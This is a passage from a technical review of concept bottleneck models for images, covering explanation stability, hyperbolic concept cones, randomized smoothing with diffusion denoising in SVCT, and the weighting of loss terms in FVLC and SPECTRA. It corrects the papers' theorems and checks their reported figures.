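Two of their side experiments are more directly relevant to whether explanations can be trusted. In one, they trained both stages jointly with 40% of the labels wrong. Class accuracy was 50.1%, far better than the 4.0% from separate training, but concept accuracy was only 57.3%. The model recognised half the birds from scores that barely reflected the concepts they were named after, which is a clear case of leakage.

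In the other, they had ChatGPT fill in the attributes for each bird species. By their measure, its answers agreed with the human labels only 21.8% of the time, yet a model trained on them reached a class accuracy of 68.5%. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels had done much more harm, probably because ChatGPT made the same mistakes for every image of a species, so even its wrong labels helped to tell species apart. Consistent errors in the machine-made labels of a label-free model could go unnoticed in the same way.

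Changing the class head can also make predictions less sensitive to noise in the concept scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives each class a prototype, a typical concept vector, and chooses the class whose prototype is nearest. In a test that pushed up to half of the concept scores to the wrong side of 0.5, this was more robust than a weighted sum, in which one wrong concept with a large weight can decide the outcome. The method changes the class head, which FVLC leaves fixed, and does not stabilise the concepts themselves.

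### Concepts as cones in hyperbolic space

A concept layer can also be more stable because of how it computes its scores, without any training for stability. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) scores a concept by whether the image lies inside the concept's region, rather than by the similarity between the image and a phrase.

Their method uses HyCoCLIP, a relative of CLIP that places images and phrases in hyperbolic space. The room in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with each level. General concepts such as "animal" lie near the centre and specific ones such as "dog" lie further out. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards, and HyCoCLIP is trained to put specific things inside the cones of more general ones.

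The half-width of the cone for concept $i$ is the angle

$$\omega_i=\arcsin\frac{2K}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert t_i\rVert},$$

where $\lVert t_i\rVert$ measures how far the phrase lies from the centre, $\kappa=0.1$ sets the curvature of the space and $K=0.04$ sets the overall width of the cones. If $\phi_i$ is the angle between the image and the axis of the cone, the concept score is

$$a_i=\max\Big(0,\ \eta-\frac{\phi_i}{\omega_i}\Big).$$

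Uyterlinde and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1.4 for CIFAR-100. A general concept at distance 0.27 has a half-width of about 70°, and a more specific one at distance 0.54 has a half-width of about 28°. An image 40° from both axes scores 0.83 for the general concept. It scores zero for the specific one because the ratio of its angle to the half-width is 1.43, just above $\eta$.

The cut-off at zero makes the concept vector sparse because most concepts drop out, whereas ordinary similarity gives every concept some score. Uyterlinde and colleagues also remove the 20% of concepts on the list that are closest to the centre, to stop very general concepts from appearing in nearly every explanation.

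They tested stability on CIFAR100-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to the CIFAR-100 test images at five levels of severity. They used Jaccard similarity to compare the concepts active on each clean image with those active on its corrupted version. To compare fairly with a label-free baseline, they thresholded the baseline's scores so that it had the same average number of active concepts.

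At the mildest corruption level, the hyperbolic model's overlap was about 0.3 higher than the baseline's on average, and the baseline's overlap fell as low as 0.3 on noise. At the most severe level, the hyperbolic model's overlap was still above 0.7, about 0.35 higher than the baseline's. The hyperbolic model was also more accurate under 13 of the 15 corruptions.

Jaccard values look worse than the equivalent top-k overlap. Two sets of the same size with a Jaccard similarity of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their concepts, so a value of 0.3 means they share 46%, and 0.7 means they share 82%. Uyterlinde and colleagues know of no earlier standard measure of explanation stability for concept bottleneck models, although Sinha and colleagues had used the same measure in 2022.

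Of the evidence from the four methods, this bears most directly on FVLC's stability of explanation, because it uses realistic disturbances and records which concepts survive. It covers stability of prediction only through accuracy and guarantees nothing for any particular picture. A concept can vanish after a tiny change if its score is barely above zero, just as it can if it is near the top-$k$ cut-off.

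However, the baseline differs slightly from the vanilla model that FVLC copies. Uyterlinde and colleagues describe the label-free model as using plain cosine similarity between image and phrase, with no learned modules, whereas the vanilla model has a trained concept layer. They also don't say which backbone the baseline used in the stability test. They did compare both kinds of score on the same backbone for accuracy and for consistency between general and specific concepts, and the cones did better.

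Because no concept layer is fitted, retraining the class head does not change the concept scores once the phrases and $\eta$ are set. This removes the variation between training runs that may account for part of the vanilla model's instability in the FVLC experiments. Rewording one concept moves only that concept's cone, though Uyterlinde and colleagues did not test how far.

The cones also let a user's correction to a general concept spread to the specific concepts inside its cone. In one example, the model mistakes a locker room for a server room. Setting "electrical equipment" to zero also switches off "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment", and the prediction changes to "locker room". The prediction stays wrong if the correction doesn't spread. However, the hierarchy is less reliable than the description "consistent by construction" suggests. On the scene dataset SUN397, the general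 concept was also active for 84% of active specific concepts at $\eta=1.5$, but for only 17% at $\eta=1.2$. The baseline's figures were 63% and 8%.

Accuracy depends heavily on the backbone. With a budget of ten concepts on CIFAR-100, the hyperbolic model reached 54.4%, against 48.9% for a label-free model whose CLIP backbone was trained on the same 20 million image-text pairs. The standard CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs. On ImageNet, with no limit on the number of concepts, the label-free model with the standard CLIP reached 73.8% and the hyperbolic model 58.1%.

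General concepts have wide cones, so a corrupted picture is less likely to fall outside them, but they also apply to many different pictures. If the hyperbolic model's active sets contain more of these concepts than the baseline's, some of its stability comes from being less specific. Matching the number of active concepts does not control for this, and removing the most general fifth of the list only partly does. Measuring the overlap between clean pictures of different classes would settle this. If that overlap is also near 0.7, the explanations are stable mostly because they barely depend on the picture.

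## Smoothing the input to keep the top concepts stable

Unlike the four methods above, randomized smoothing can prove that the output for a particular image is stable. It adds random noise to the input many times and combines the outputs. Under enough noise, two similar images become hard to tell apart, so their combined outputs must be similar too. Hu and colleagues use this in the Stable Vision Concept Transformer (SVCT), a concept model for medical images.

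SVCT's backbone is a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Its concept layer is label-free. The class head receives both the concept scores $g(x)$ and the backbone features $b(x)$, so SVCT is not a strict bottleneck. Hu and colleagues use the name Vision Concept Transformer (VCT) for the version without smoothing.

They define stability with a radius $R$. Every input $x'$ with $\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le R$ must satisfy

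$$V_k(g(x'),g(x))\ge\beta,\qquad D_\alpha\big(y(x)\,\Vert\,y(x')\big)\le\gamma,$$

where $y(x)$ now stands for the class probabilities for image $x$. These are FVLC's two stability conditions with the disturbance moved from the concept vector to the input, and there is no vanilla model to match.

$D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. For class probabilities $p$ and $q$ and any $\alpha>1$,

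$$D_\alpha(p\,\Vert\,q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,q_i^{1-\alpha}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are equal, and it generally changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Noise alone would make an ordinary network less accurate, so SVCT removes most of it before computing the concepts. It does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used the same four-step procedure to protect image classifiers.

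1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the input, giving $x+S$.
2. Find the diffusion step with the same amount of noise. At step $t$ the diffusion model expects an image scaled by $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ plus noise of variance $1-\beta_t$. (The constant $\beta_t$ has nothing to do with the overlap threshold $\beta$.) Multiplying $x+S$ by $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ gives the right scale and noise of variance $\beta_t\sigma^2$. The two variances match when $\sigma^2=(1-\beta_t)/\beta_t$.
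3. Run the denoiser for that step.
4. Compute the concept scores and the prediction from the cleaned image.

Hu and colleagues set $\sigma=8/255\approx0.0314$, so $\sigma^2\approx0.00098$ and $\beta_t=1/(1+\sigma^2)\approx0.9990$. Scaling the image by $\sqrt{\beta_t}\approx0.9995$ darkens it by about 0.05%. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the noise is about eight of the 256 brightness levels, faint but visible on smooth areas.

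The formulas add the noise to the transformer's token embeddings (the vectors that represent the image patches), but the text also describes adding noise to the image. The image is more likely, since the usual diffusion denoisers work on images.

In an earlier method for stabilizing a vision transformer's attention maps, Hu and colleagues matched noise of 8/255 to step 45 and described 45 backward steps of denoising. Their timings suggest they used a single pass, because one image took nearly as long at step 8 (0.318 seconds) as at step 193 (0.333 seconds). Carlini and colleagues recommend a single pass, which is faster and gave more accurate predictions. They suspect that each further pass adds noise that destroys information about the original image.

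Even a single pass takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues list the same amount of computation for SVCT as for a plain vision transformer, so their figure for SVCT must leave out the denoiser. When Kurek and colleagues replicated the attention method, denoising lengthened a segmentation experiment from about one hour to ten. They confirmed that the method makes explanations more stable under attack, but disputed the claim that it is efficient.

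### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem turns stable class probabilities into a stable class. Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the two largest class probabilities for $x$. If a model meets the definition and

$$\gamma\le-\ln\Big(1-p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}+2\big(\tfrac12(p_{(1)}^{1-\alpha}+p_{(2)}^{1-\alpha})\big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\Big),$$

then every input within $R$ of $x$ gets the same predicted class. The right-hand side is the smallest divergence that could put another class level with the leader. For $\alpha=2$ it simplifies to

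$$-\ln\Big(1-\frac{(p_{(1)}-p_{(2)})^2}{p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}}\Big),$$

so a wider lead allows a larger $\gamma$. With two classes and $\gamma=0.1$, the leading class needs a probability of at least 65.4%.

The theorem needs two small corrections. Kurek and colleagues point out that the inequality must be strict, because at equality the two classes can tie. The order of the distributions in the divergence must also be reversed. Suppose the class probabilities are (0.654, 0.346) for the original image and (0.499, 0.501) for the altered one. At $\alpha=2$ the divergence is 0.092 in the order that the definition uses, and the theorem's limit is 0.0997. With $\gamma=0.095$ both requirements hold, yet the predicted class has changed. The theorem is correct with the reverse order, in which the divergence is 0.101 and exceeds the limit. The error in the order doesn't weaken SVCT's guarantee, because the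 noise limits the divergence in both orders.

The second theorem specifies how much noise is enough. SVCT meets the definition if

$$\sigma^2\ge\max\Big\{\frac{\alpha R^2}{2K},\ \frac{\alpha R^2}{2\gamma}\Big\},$$

where $K$ is the smallest divergence that could replace too many of the top concepts. Let $w$ be the smoothed concept vector, and let $k_0=\lfloor(1-\beta)k\rfloor+1$ be the smallest number of lost concepts that breaks the overlap condition. The set $\mathcal S$ contains the $k_0$ lowest concepts inside the top $k$ and the $k_0$ highest outside it. After some algebra, the expression that Hu and colleagues give becomes

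$$K=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\ln\Big((2k_0)^{1-1/\alpha}\big(\textstyle\sum_{i\in\mathcal S}w_i^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha}+\sum_{i\notin\mathcal S}w_i\Big).$$

If the concepts on either side of the cut-off have equal scores, $K$ is zero and no amount of noise is enough. For the vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with $\alpha=2$ and no change in the top concepts allowed, $K$ is 0.049 for the top concept and 0.020 for the top two.

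#### Why noise limits the divergence

After step 1, the original image and the altered one are each a random cloud of noisy images. Both clouds are Gaussian with the same spread, and their centres are $\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$ apart. The Rényi divergence between them is exactly

$$\frac{\alpha\lVert x-x'\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\le\frac{\alpha R^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Doubling the noise therefore cuts the divergence to a quarter.

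The denoiser, the concept layer and the class head then apply the same computation to both clouds, which cannot increase the divergence between them. If the denoised images were easier to tell apart than the noisy ones, anyone with the noisy images could tell those apart just as easily by running the denoiser first. The limit therefore holds for any denoiser. A good one keeps the model accurate but does not enlarge the guaranteed radius.

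#### A gap in the proof for concepts

This argument limits the divergence between two distributions of random concept vectors. $K$, however, treats a single concept vector as a probability distribution, with positive entries that sum to one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) connected the two for saliency maps in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, the model for this part of the proof. For each noisy copy of an image, they ranked the pixels by importance and replaced each pixel's score with a fixed number of points for its rank, with the points summing to one. Averaging these points over the copies gives a probability distribution computed from the noisy images, so the limit applies to it.

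SVCT returns the raw concept scores, which can be negative and need not sum to one, so the theorem doesn't prove that SVCT's top concepts are stable. Awarding concepts points by rank, as Liu and colleagues do, would fix this. The theorem's claim about predictions holds if the model averages its class probabilities over the noise, because those probabilities sum to one.

The proof also has the same error that Kurek and colleagues found in the attention method. The lemma behind $K$ minimises the divergence over vectors that keep enough of the top concepts, but that minimum is zero because the original vector is one of them. The lemma should minimise over vectors that lose too many of the top concepts. The printed formula gives the minimum for that case, so the error is in the lemma's wording.

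### The guaranteed radius and the tested perturbations

Solving the prediction part of the second theorem for $R$ gives

$$R=\sigma\sqrt{2\gamma/\alpha}.$$

With $\sigma=8/255$, $\alpha=2$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the radius is $0.0314\times0.316\approx0.0099$ in Euclidean norm. Even if repaired, the concept part would give smaller radii in the three-concept example, 0.0069 for the top concept and 0.0044 for the top two.

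Hu and colleagues test perturbations far larger than the guaranteed radius, with sizes of 6/255 to 10/255. These sizes appear to limit the change to each pixel value, as they do by default in their attention experiments. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by 10/255 gives a Euclidean norm of $0.0392\times388\approx15.2$, about 1,500 times the guaranteed radius. Even rounding an image to 256 brightness levels changes it by about 0.44, or 44 times the radius. If 10/255 instead limited the Euclidean norm of the whole change, it would still be about four times the radius.

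More confident predictions help only a little. If the smoothed model gives one of two classes a probability of 99%, the first theorem allows $\gamma$ to be almost 3.2, which raises the radius to 0.056. More noise would also increase the radius, but reaching 15.2 with $\gamma=0.1$ would take noise with a standard deviation of 48, which would destroy the image because pixels run only from 0 to 1.

To get a useful guarantee, Carlini and colleagues used noise of 0.25 to 1.0, at least eight times as much as SVCT, and drew 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture to estimate the class probabilities reliably. For 71% of the test images, they could prove that the predicted class was right and stayed right under any change of norm up to 0.5. Hu and colleagues report averages over ten runs, which are too few for such a proof. Even if ten noisy copies all get the same class, one can be 95% confident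 only that the true probability of that class is above 74%.

SVCT's theorems cover only changes much smaller than rounding error, so any stability at 10/255 is purely an experimental finding.

### Results on medical images

Hu and colleagues used four datasets:

- HAM10000, with 10,015 photographs of skin lesions in seven classes (79 concepts).
- Covid19-CT, with 746 lung scans (21 concepts).
- BloodMNIST, with pictures of eight types of blood cell (82 concepts).
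- OCT2017, with 84,484 scans of the retina in four classes (48 concepts).

They perturbed the images with ten steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255. FVLC also uses this method to search for harmful noise. The table gives the results at 10/255, with accuracy before and after the attack.

| | HAM10000 | Covid19-CT | BloodMNIST | OCT2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative concept change, label-free model | 0.403 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.406 |
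| Relative concept change, VCT | 0.464 | 0.894 | 0.806 | 0.395 |
| Relative concept change, SVCT | 0.173 | 0.710 | 0.506 | 0.362 |
| Accuracy (%), label-free model | 93.6 → 88.7 | 79.8 → 65.1 | 95.0 → 75.6 | 97.5 → 90.6 |
| Accuracy (%), VCT | 99.0 → 95.3 | 80.6 → 68.9 | 96.2 → 87.7 | 99.1 → 96.3 |
| Accuracy (%), SVCT | 99.1 → 97.2 | 81.4 → 71.7 | 97.0 → 92.7 | 99.5 → 98.5 |

SVCT has the smallest concept change and the highest accuracy in every column, but its gain in concept stability varies widely across datasets. Its concept change is 57% smaller than the label-free model's on HAM10000, but less than 2% smaller on Covid19-CT. On these lung scans, the attack still turns the concept vector by about 42 degrees, so a doctor would probably not consider the explanation stable.

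The comparison with VCT isolates the effect of smoothing better because both models have the same structure. Smoothing reduces the concept change by 63% on HAM10000, 37% on BloodMNIST, 21% on Covid19-CT and 8% on OCT2017.

Hu and colleagues repeated the experiments with two new concept lists. On HAM10000, SVCT's concept change with these lists was 0.326 and 0.263, or 20% and 36% below the label-free model's, so the first list gave the best result of the three. On Covid19-CT, both new lists gave better results than the first, with reductions of 15% and 9%. The reductions were most consistent on BloodMNIST, where they ranged from 25% to 28%.

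The 99% accuracy on HAM10000 may be inflated. Hu and colleagues balanced the classes by adding resampled pictures from the rare classes. If they did this before setting aside the test images, copies of the same picture could be in both the training and test sets.

As with FVLC, the definition is about top-k overlap, but the experiments don't measure that overlap. Hu and colleagues add a second measure, the cosine similarity between the two concept vectors, but it contains almost the same information as the relative change. For two vectors of equal length and cosine similarity $s$, the relative change is $\sqrt{2(1-s)}$. On Covid19-CT, the similarity of 0.739 would imply a change of 0.72, close to the 0.71 in the table.

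#### Denoising does most of the work

Hu and colleagues also removed the noise step and the denoising step, one at a time. The table gives relative concept change at 10/255, with accuracy under the same attack in brackets.

| | HAM10000 | Covid19-CT | BloodMNIST | OCT2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.464 (92.6%) | 0.894 (68.2%) | 0.806 (80.6%) | 0.395 (95.4%) |
| Smoothing only | 0.402 (92.7%) | 0.786 (69.1%) | 0.694 (81.1%) | 0.387 (97.0%) |
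| Denoising only | 0.331 (96.1%) | 0.716 (70.0%) | 0.499 (90.2%) | 0.371 (98.1%) |
| Both | 0.173 (97.2%) | 0.710 (71.7%) | 0.506 (92.7%) | 0.362 (98.5%) |

Denoising alone works better than smoothing alone on every dataset, for both concepts and accuracy. On Covid19-CT and BloodMNIST, adding smoothing to denoising makes almost no difference to the concepts. The combination does much better than denoising alone only on HAM10000.

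The theorems would suggest the opposite. The guarantee comes entirely from the random noise, so smoothing without a denoiser has the same guaranteed radius for the same $\gamma$, and denoising without random noise has no guarantee. The denoiser probably helps because it removes part of the attack along with the ordinary noise, an effect the theorems don't describe.

The accuracy gains in this table look too large. The model with neither component is VCT, and its concept changes are identical to VCT's in the main comparison, but its accuracy under attack is lower. On BloodMNIST, it is 80.6% here and 87.7% in the main comparison. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

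### Whether the attack took the smoothing into account

A gradient-based attack uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. For SVCT, that gradient has to pass through the denoiser and should be averaged over several draws of the noise. If Hu and colleagues instead computed it on the unprotected VCT, the denoiser only had to remove a perturbation designed for a different model, which is much easier. They do not specify which model they used to compute the gradient. They also write in a limitations section that they tested SVCT only against Gaussian noise, which contradicts their description of the attack.

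In their work on attention maps, Hu and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier itself. They started from images that it classified correctly within the guaranteed radius and found harmful changes for 23% of them at 1.5 times the radius and 64% at twice the radius. They report no such test for SVCT, so its results at 10/255 may overstate how well it resists an attacker who knows about the denoiser.

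The attack may also have targeted the predicted class and changed the concepts only as a side effect. This is a likely reason why VCT's concepts changed more than the label-free model's on three of the four datasets, even though both models compute concept scores in the same way. The attack's direction would then depend on the class head, which differs between the two models. An attack aimed at the top concepts, like the one Sinha and colleagues used, could do more damage to the explanation.

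### The side path around the concepts

SVCT's high accuracy comes at a cost to faithfulness. With the backbone features as a second input to the class head, the class scores are

$$A\,b(x)+B\,g(x)=(A+BW_c)\,b(x),$$

where $W_c$ is the concept layer, $A$ contains the weights on the features and $B$ the weights on the concepts (leaving out the constant offset). The right-hand side shows that a class head with weights $A+BW_c$ on the features and zero on every concept would make the same prediction for every image. The concept scores are a linear function of the features, so they contain nothing that a linear class head could not get from the features directly.

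This explains why VCT comes within one percentage point of the standard classifier on all four datasets. It also means that accuracy doesn't measure how much the concepts matter, because many combinations of $A$ and $B$ give identical predictions. The choice among them depends on the sparsity penalty and on the relative sizes of the features and the scores.

If $B$ were zero, both conditions in the definition could hold even if the concepts were the same for every image and had no effect on the diagnosis. User corrections would also become ineffective. For example, if the features favour "Covid" by 6 points and the concepts can shift the result by at most 2 points either way, a doctor could rewrite every concept without changing the diagnosis.

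SVCT's concepts do have some influence on its predictions. Hu and colleagues show a few images where changing concept values changes the prediction, including a lung scan that the model classifies correctly only after its concept values are corrected. They don't report how often this works.

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes a direct test for models with a side path. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same when the side path is removed. A score of 1 means the concepts alone would give the same prediction for every image. A thousand test images are enough to estimate the score to within about four percentage points with 95% confidence. Hu and colleagues report nothing comparable for SVCT.

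The side path isn't needed for stability. Hu and colleagues also applied noise and denoising to a plain label-free model, which has no side path, and report that its explanations were about as stable as SVCT's, though they don't give the numbers. The smoothed label-free model was 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than SVCT on unperturbed images and 4 to 12 points less accurate under the attack at 10/255.

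## Choosing the weights that balance the aims

Each of FVLC's aims is easy to achieve on its own. Copying the vanilla model reproduces its explanations and predictions exactly, but doesn't make them more stable. A class head with zero weight on every concept makes predictions perfectly stable, because it predicts the same class for every image. A concept layer made entirely of zeros does the same for explanations, because every image then has the same concept vector.

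Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, discuss this problem for explanations that score the input features. They define sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a given radius, and point out that a constant explanation minimises it. They therefore pair it with a second measure, infidelity:

$$\mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

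Here $\Phi(x)$ contains the importance scores and $I$ is a large random change to the input. Infidelity is low if the scores correctly predict how much the output changes. Moderate smoothing, which averages the explanations of nearby inputs, improved both measures in most of their experiments, so making explanations more stable doesn't always make them less faithful. However, *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that such averaging can also drastically reduce faithfulness.

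Infidelity alone would not reveal a trivial class head in a concept bottleneck model. If $I$ is a change to the concept scores and the head is linear, the class weights predict the change in the class score perfectly, so infidelity is zero for every linear head, including one whose weights are all zero. The explanation for that head is that no concept matters. This explanation is stable and faithful, and only the head's poor accuracy shows that something is wrong.

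### Penalties and constraints

Lai and colleagues first state the problem as a constrained optimization, then turn their conditions into weighted penalties. In the constrained version, the new predictions should be as close as possible to the vanilla model's, with a limit on how far noise can move them and minimum overlaps for the leading concepts.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for requirements a model must meet, because a penalty's weight doesn't specify the level the model will reach. In one of their examples, a network had to keep about half its parameters, and finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs.

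Sometimes no penalty weight gives the solution to the constrained problem. Suppose we minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x\le0.6$. The solution has $\sin x=0.6$ and $\cos x=0.8$. The penalty version minimises $\cos x+\lambda\sin x$, where $\lambda$ is the weight. For any $\lambda$ below 1 the solution is $x=\pi/2$, which violates the constraint, and for any $\lambda$ above 1 it is $x=0$, which satisfies the constraint by far more than necessary.

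An alternative is to keep the threshold and let the weight adjust during training. If $h$ is the quantity to limit, $\varepsilon$ its threshold and $\eta$ a step size, the update is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(h-\varepsilon)\big).$$

The weight grows while the model violates the constraint and shrinks when the model more than satisfies it. This could suit FVLC because the update needs only the value of $h$, not its gradient, so the actual top-k overlap could set the weight while the differentiable substitute trains the concept layer. But a model that meets the threshold on training images may still miss it on new ones. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that penalties may be more appropriate for soft preferences.

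### Equal weights and unequal influence

With fixed weights, the influence of a loss term depends on the size of its gradient, and so on its units. FVLC's two prediction terms, $L_1$ and $L_3$, measure divergences between probabilities, whereas its two explanation terms, $L_2$ and $L_4$, are in the units of the concept scores. If both the vanilla and the new model divided all their concept scores by ten, and the class head multiplied its weights by ten, every prediction would stay the same but $L_2$ would fall to a tenth of its value. The vanilla model's training loss does not fix the scale of the scores, so unless the code standardises them, the influence of $L_2$ depends partly on the scale that training happened to produce.

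A loss's influence on training depends on the size of its gradients as well as its weight, so a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large influence. *SL-CBM* (2026), which presents a concept model that also locates concepts in the image, uses a weight of 1 for the classification loss and 10,000 for the concept loss. Without the gradient sizes, this ratio doesn't show which loss matters more.

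Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, measure the gradients and set the weights accordingly. Their model, EA-CBM, learns from annotated regions where the evidence for each concept should be, which adds three terms to the loss. For each term $u$ they choose a ratio $r_u$ and compute

$$\lambda_u=r_u\,\frac{g_{\text{concept}}}{g_u},$$

where $g_{\text{concept}}$ and $g_u$ are the lengths of the gradients of the concept loss and of term $u$. If these are 2 and 0.04, for example, a ratio of 0.5 gives a weight of 25. They do this once per term, when its gradient is first nonzero, and cap the weight at 100. Halving or doubling the three ratios and three other settings, one at a time, changed accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points on three datasets.

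This calculation would have shown that FVLC's term for stable explanations, $L_4$, has no gradient as printed, so no weight can give it any influence.

### The settings of FVLC

Lai and colleagues list a weight of 0.01 for each of the four terms. In the main text and on the project page, every term has its own weight, so all four are weighted equally and the shared factor of 0.01 only makes each step of plain gradient descent smaller. In the appendix, both the derivation and the algorithm leave $L_1$ unweighted, which would give it 100 times the weight of each other term. The main text is probably the better guide, since the paper lists four weights and the appendix uses only three.

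In the earlier example with the vanilla vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), both versions favour the same leading scores. The vanilla vector already minimises the equally weighted sum and has $L_1=0$, so giving $L_1$ more weight cannot make another vector better. But if training starts from a random layer, the appendix version would mostly learn to match the vanilla predictions, and its leading concepts could still be far from the vanilla model's when training stops.

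The missing values of $k_1$ and $k_2$ matter for the same reason. $L_2$ averages over the leading concepts, so the weight it puts on each one is proportional to $1/k_1$. Each leading concept gets a tenth as much weight with $k_1=50$ as with $k_1=5$. The choice of $k_1$ also changes how many concepts the model has to preserve. On CIFAR-10, with 128 concepts, raising $k_1$ from 5 to 64 means protecting half the list instead of a short explanation.

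Lai and colleagues write that they carefully adjusted their parameters for the best performance, but they report no sweep over different weights, only a comparison that switches terms on and off. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* tests four values for each of its two loss weights, with three seeds per setting. One weight had little effect on most measures. Lowering the other, which multiplies the concept loss, improved class accuracy, and concept quality declined slightly only at the lowest value. Without a similar table for FVLC, readers cannot tell whether its results depend on the choice of 0.01.

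### SPECTRA and its sweep

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, reports a sweep for SPECTRA, a method that penalises class heads whose predicted class could change with a small change in the concept scores. Sridhar tested it on 15 of the 200 bird species in CUB, using all 312 attributes as concepts, with scores between 0 and 1 and a linear class head.

#### The smallest change that flips the class

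Let the score of class $i$ be $w_i\cdot c+b_i$. If the model currently predicts class $y$, its lead over another class $t$ is

$$m_t=(w_y-w_t)\cdot c+b_y-b_t.$$

A change $\delta$ to the concept vector closes this lead when $(w_t-w_y)\cdot\delta=m_t$. The most efficient direction is along $w_t-w_y$, because any movement at right angles to it leaves the lead unchanged. The smallest change is therefore

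$$\delta_t=\frac{m_t}{\lVert w_t-w_y\rVert^2}\,(w_t-w_y),\qquad \lVert\delta_t\rVert=\frac{m_t}{\lVert w_t-w_y\rVert}.$$

Sridhar adds a tiny constant to $m_t$ so that class $t$ overtakes the predicted class. The flip distance $\rho$ is the smallest of these lengths over all other classes.

The two-class head from the earlier examples gives class A the first concept's score and class B twice the second's. For concept scores (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), B leads by 0.1 and the two weight vectors are $\sqrt5$ apart, so $\rho\approx0.045$. The change of this length that ties the classes is (0.02, −0.04, 0), which brings both class scores to 0.52.

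#### The loss and its trivial solution

SPECTRA trains the whole model on

$$L=L_{\text{concept}}+L_{\text{class}}-\lambda_s\ln(1+\rho^2),$$

averaged over the images. The weight on the last term rises in equal steps over the first five of 50 epochs, so that the term doesn't dominate before the model has learned the concepts. Sridhar computes $\rho$ from the human concept labels, not from the predicted scores. The penalty therefore acts directly only on the class head, which FVLC freezes, and does nothing to stabilise the concept scores themselves.

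For any positive $\lambda_s$, training can reduce this loss without limit by moving towards a head that does not use the concepts. Shrinking the differences between the class weights while keeping the offsets $b_i$ apart makes $\rho$ arbitrarily large. Once the offsets dominate the lead, each halving of those differences doubles $\rho$ and lowers the last term by about $1.39\lambda_s$. By then the head is no longer using the concepts, but guessing among 15 species gives a class loss of only $\ln15\approx2.71$. Two halvings make up for that with $\lambda_s=1$, and about twenty do with $\lambda_s=0.1$. Whether training reaches such a head depends on $\lambda_s$, the starting point and the length of training.

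The loss has no minimum to converge to, although Sridhar argues that its convexity in the head's parameters ensures convergence. The paper also presents a lower bound on $\rho^2$ as a guarantee that robustness grows exponentially with $\lambda_s$, but over the tested range the bound holds for every class head, including one trained without the penalty. Squaring $\rho$ also discards its sign, so the penalty favors heads that put misclassified examples far on the wrong side of the boundary.

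#### Results of the sweep

| Penalty weight $\lambda_s$ | Accuracy | Reported norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.075 | 73.3% | 0.84 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 0.3 | 54.9% | 49 million |
| 1.0 | 46.0% | 37 million |

The norm is meant to measure the smallest successful change. The paper's abstract reports that SPECTRA raises the norm from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but no single model does both. The norm exceeds 4,200 at $\lambda_s=0.1$, where accuracy is 10.6 points below that of the model with no penalty. The 2.2% figure matches $\lambda_s=0.083$, the setting Sridhar recommends, where the norm is 14.3.

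Even that loss is 2.0 points relative to the model with no penalty, but 7.1 points relative to the model with $\lambda_s=0.004$. A light penalty may improve accuracy. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, adding an interpretability loss gave better task performance than the task loss alone. But Sridhar reports no error bars, and CUB has only about 29 test images per species, so with its usual split the standard error of each accuracy figure would be about two points.

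The largest norms cannot be true flip distances. Each concept vector has 312 scores between 0 and 1, so no two vectors are more than $\sqrt{312}\approx17.7$ apart. If a bird's flip distance were larger than that, no possible concept vector would change its predicted class. But a head that did not use the concepts would get only about one bird in 15 right, and the model at $\lambda_s=0.1$ gets 61.6% right. The model's predictions therefore vary with the concepts, so for most birds some change smaller than 17.7 must be enough to flip the class.

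The way Sridhar calculates the change may explain this contradiction. By default, the paper's algorithm looks for a change that makes all the other classes tie just behind the target class, which can be far larger than the $\delta_t$ derived above. Suppose three classes have scores $c_1$, $c_2$ and $1.001c_2-1$, and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.5). The first class leads, and a change of about 0.07 lets the second overtake it. But all three tie only at (1000, 1000), so the algorithm returns a change of about 1,400. Similarly, a few species with nearly identical weights and different offsets could produce a very large norm while the head still uses concepts to distinguish the others. This would also fit the falling accuracy.

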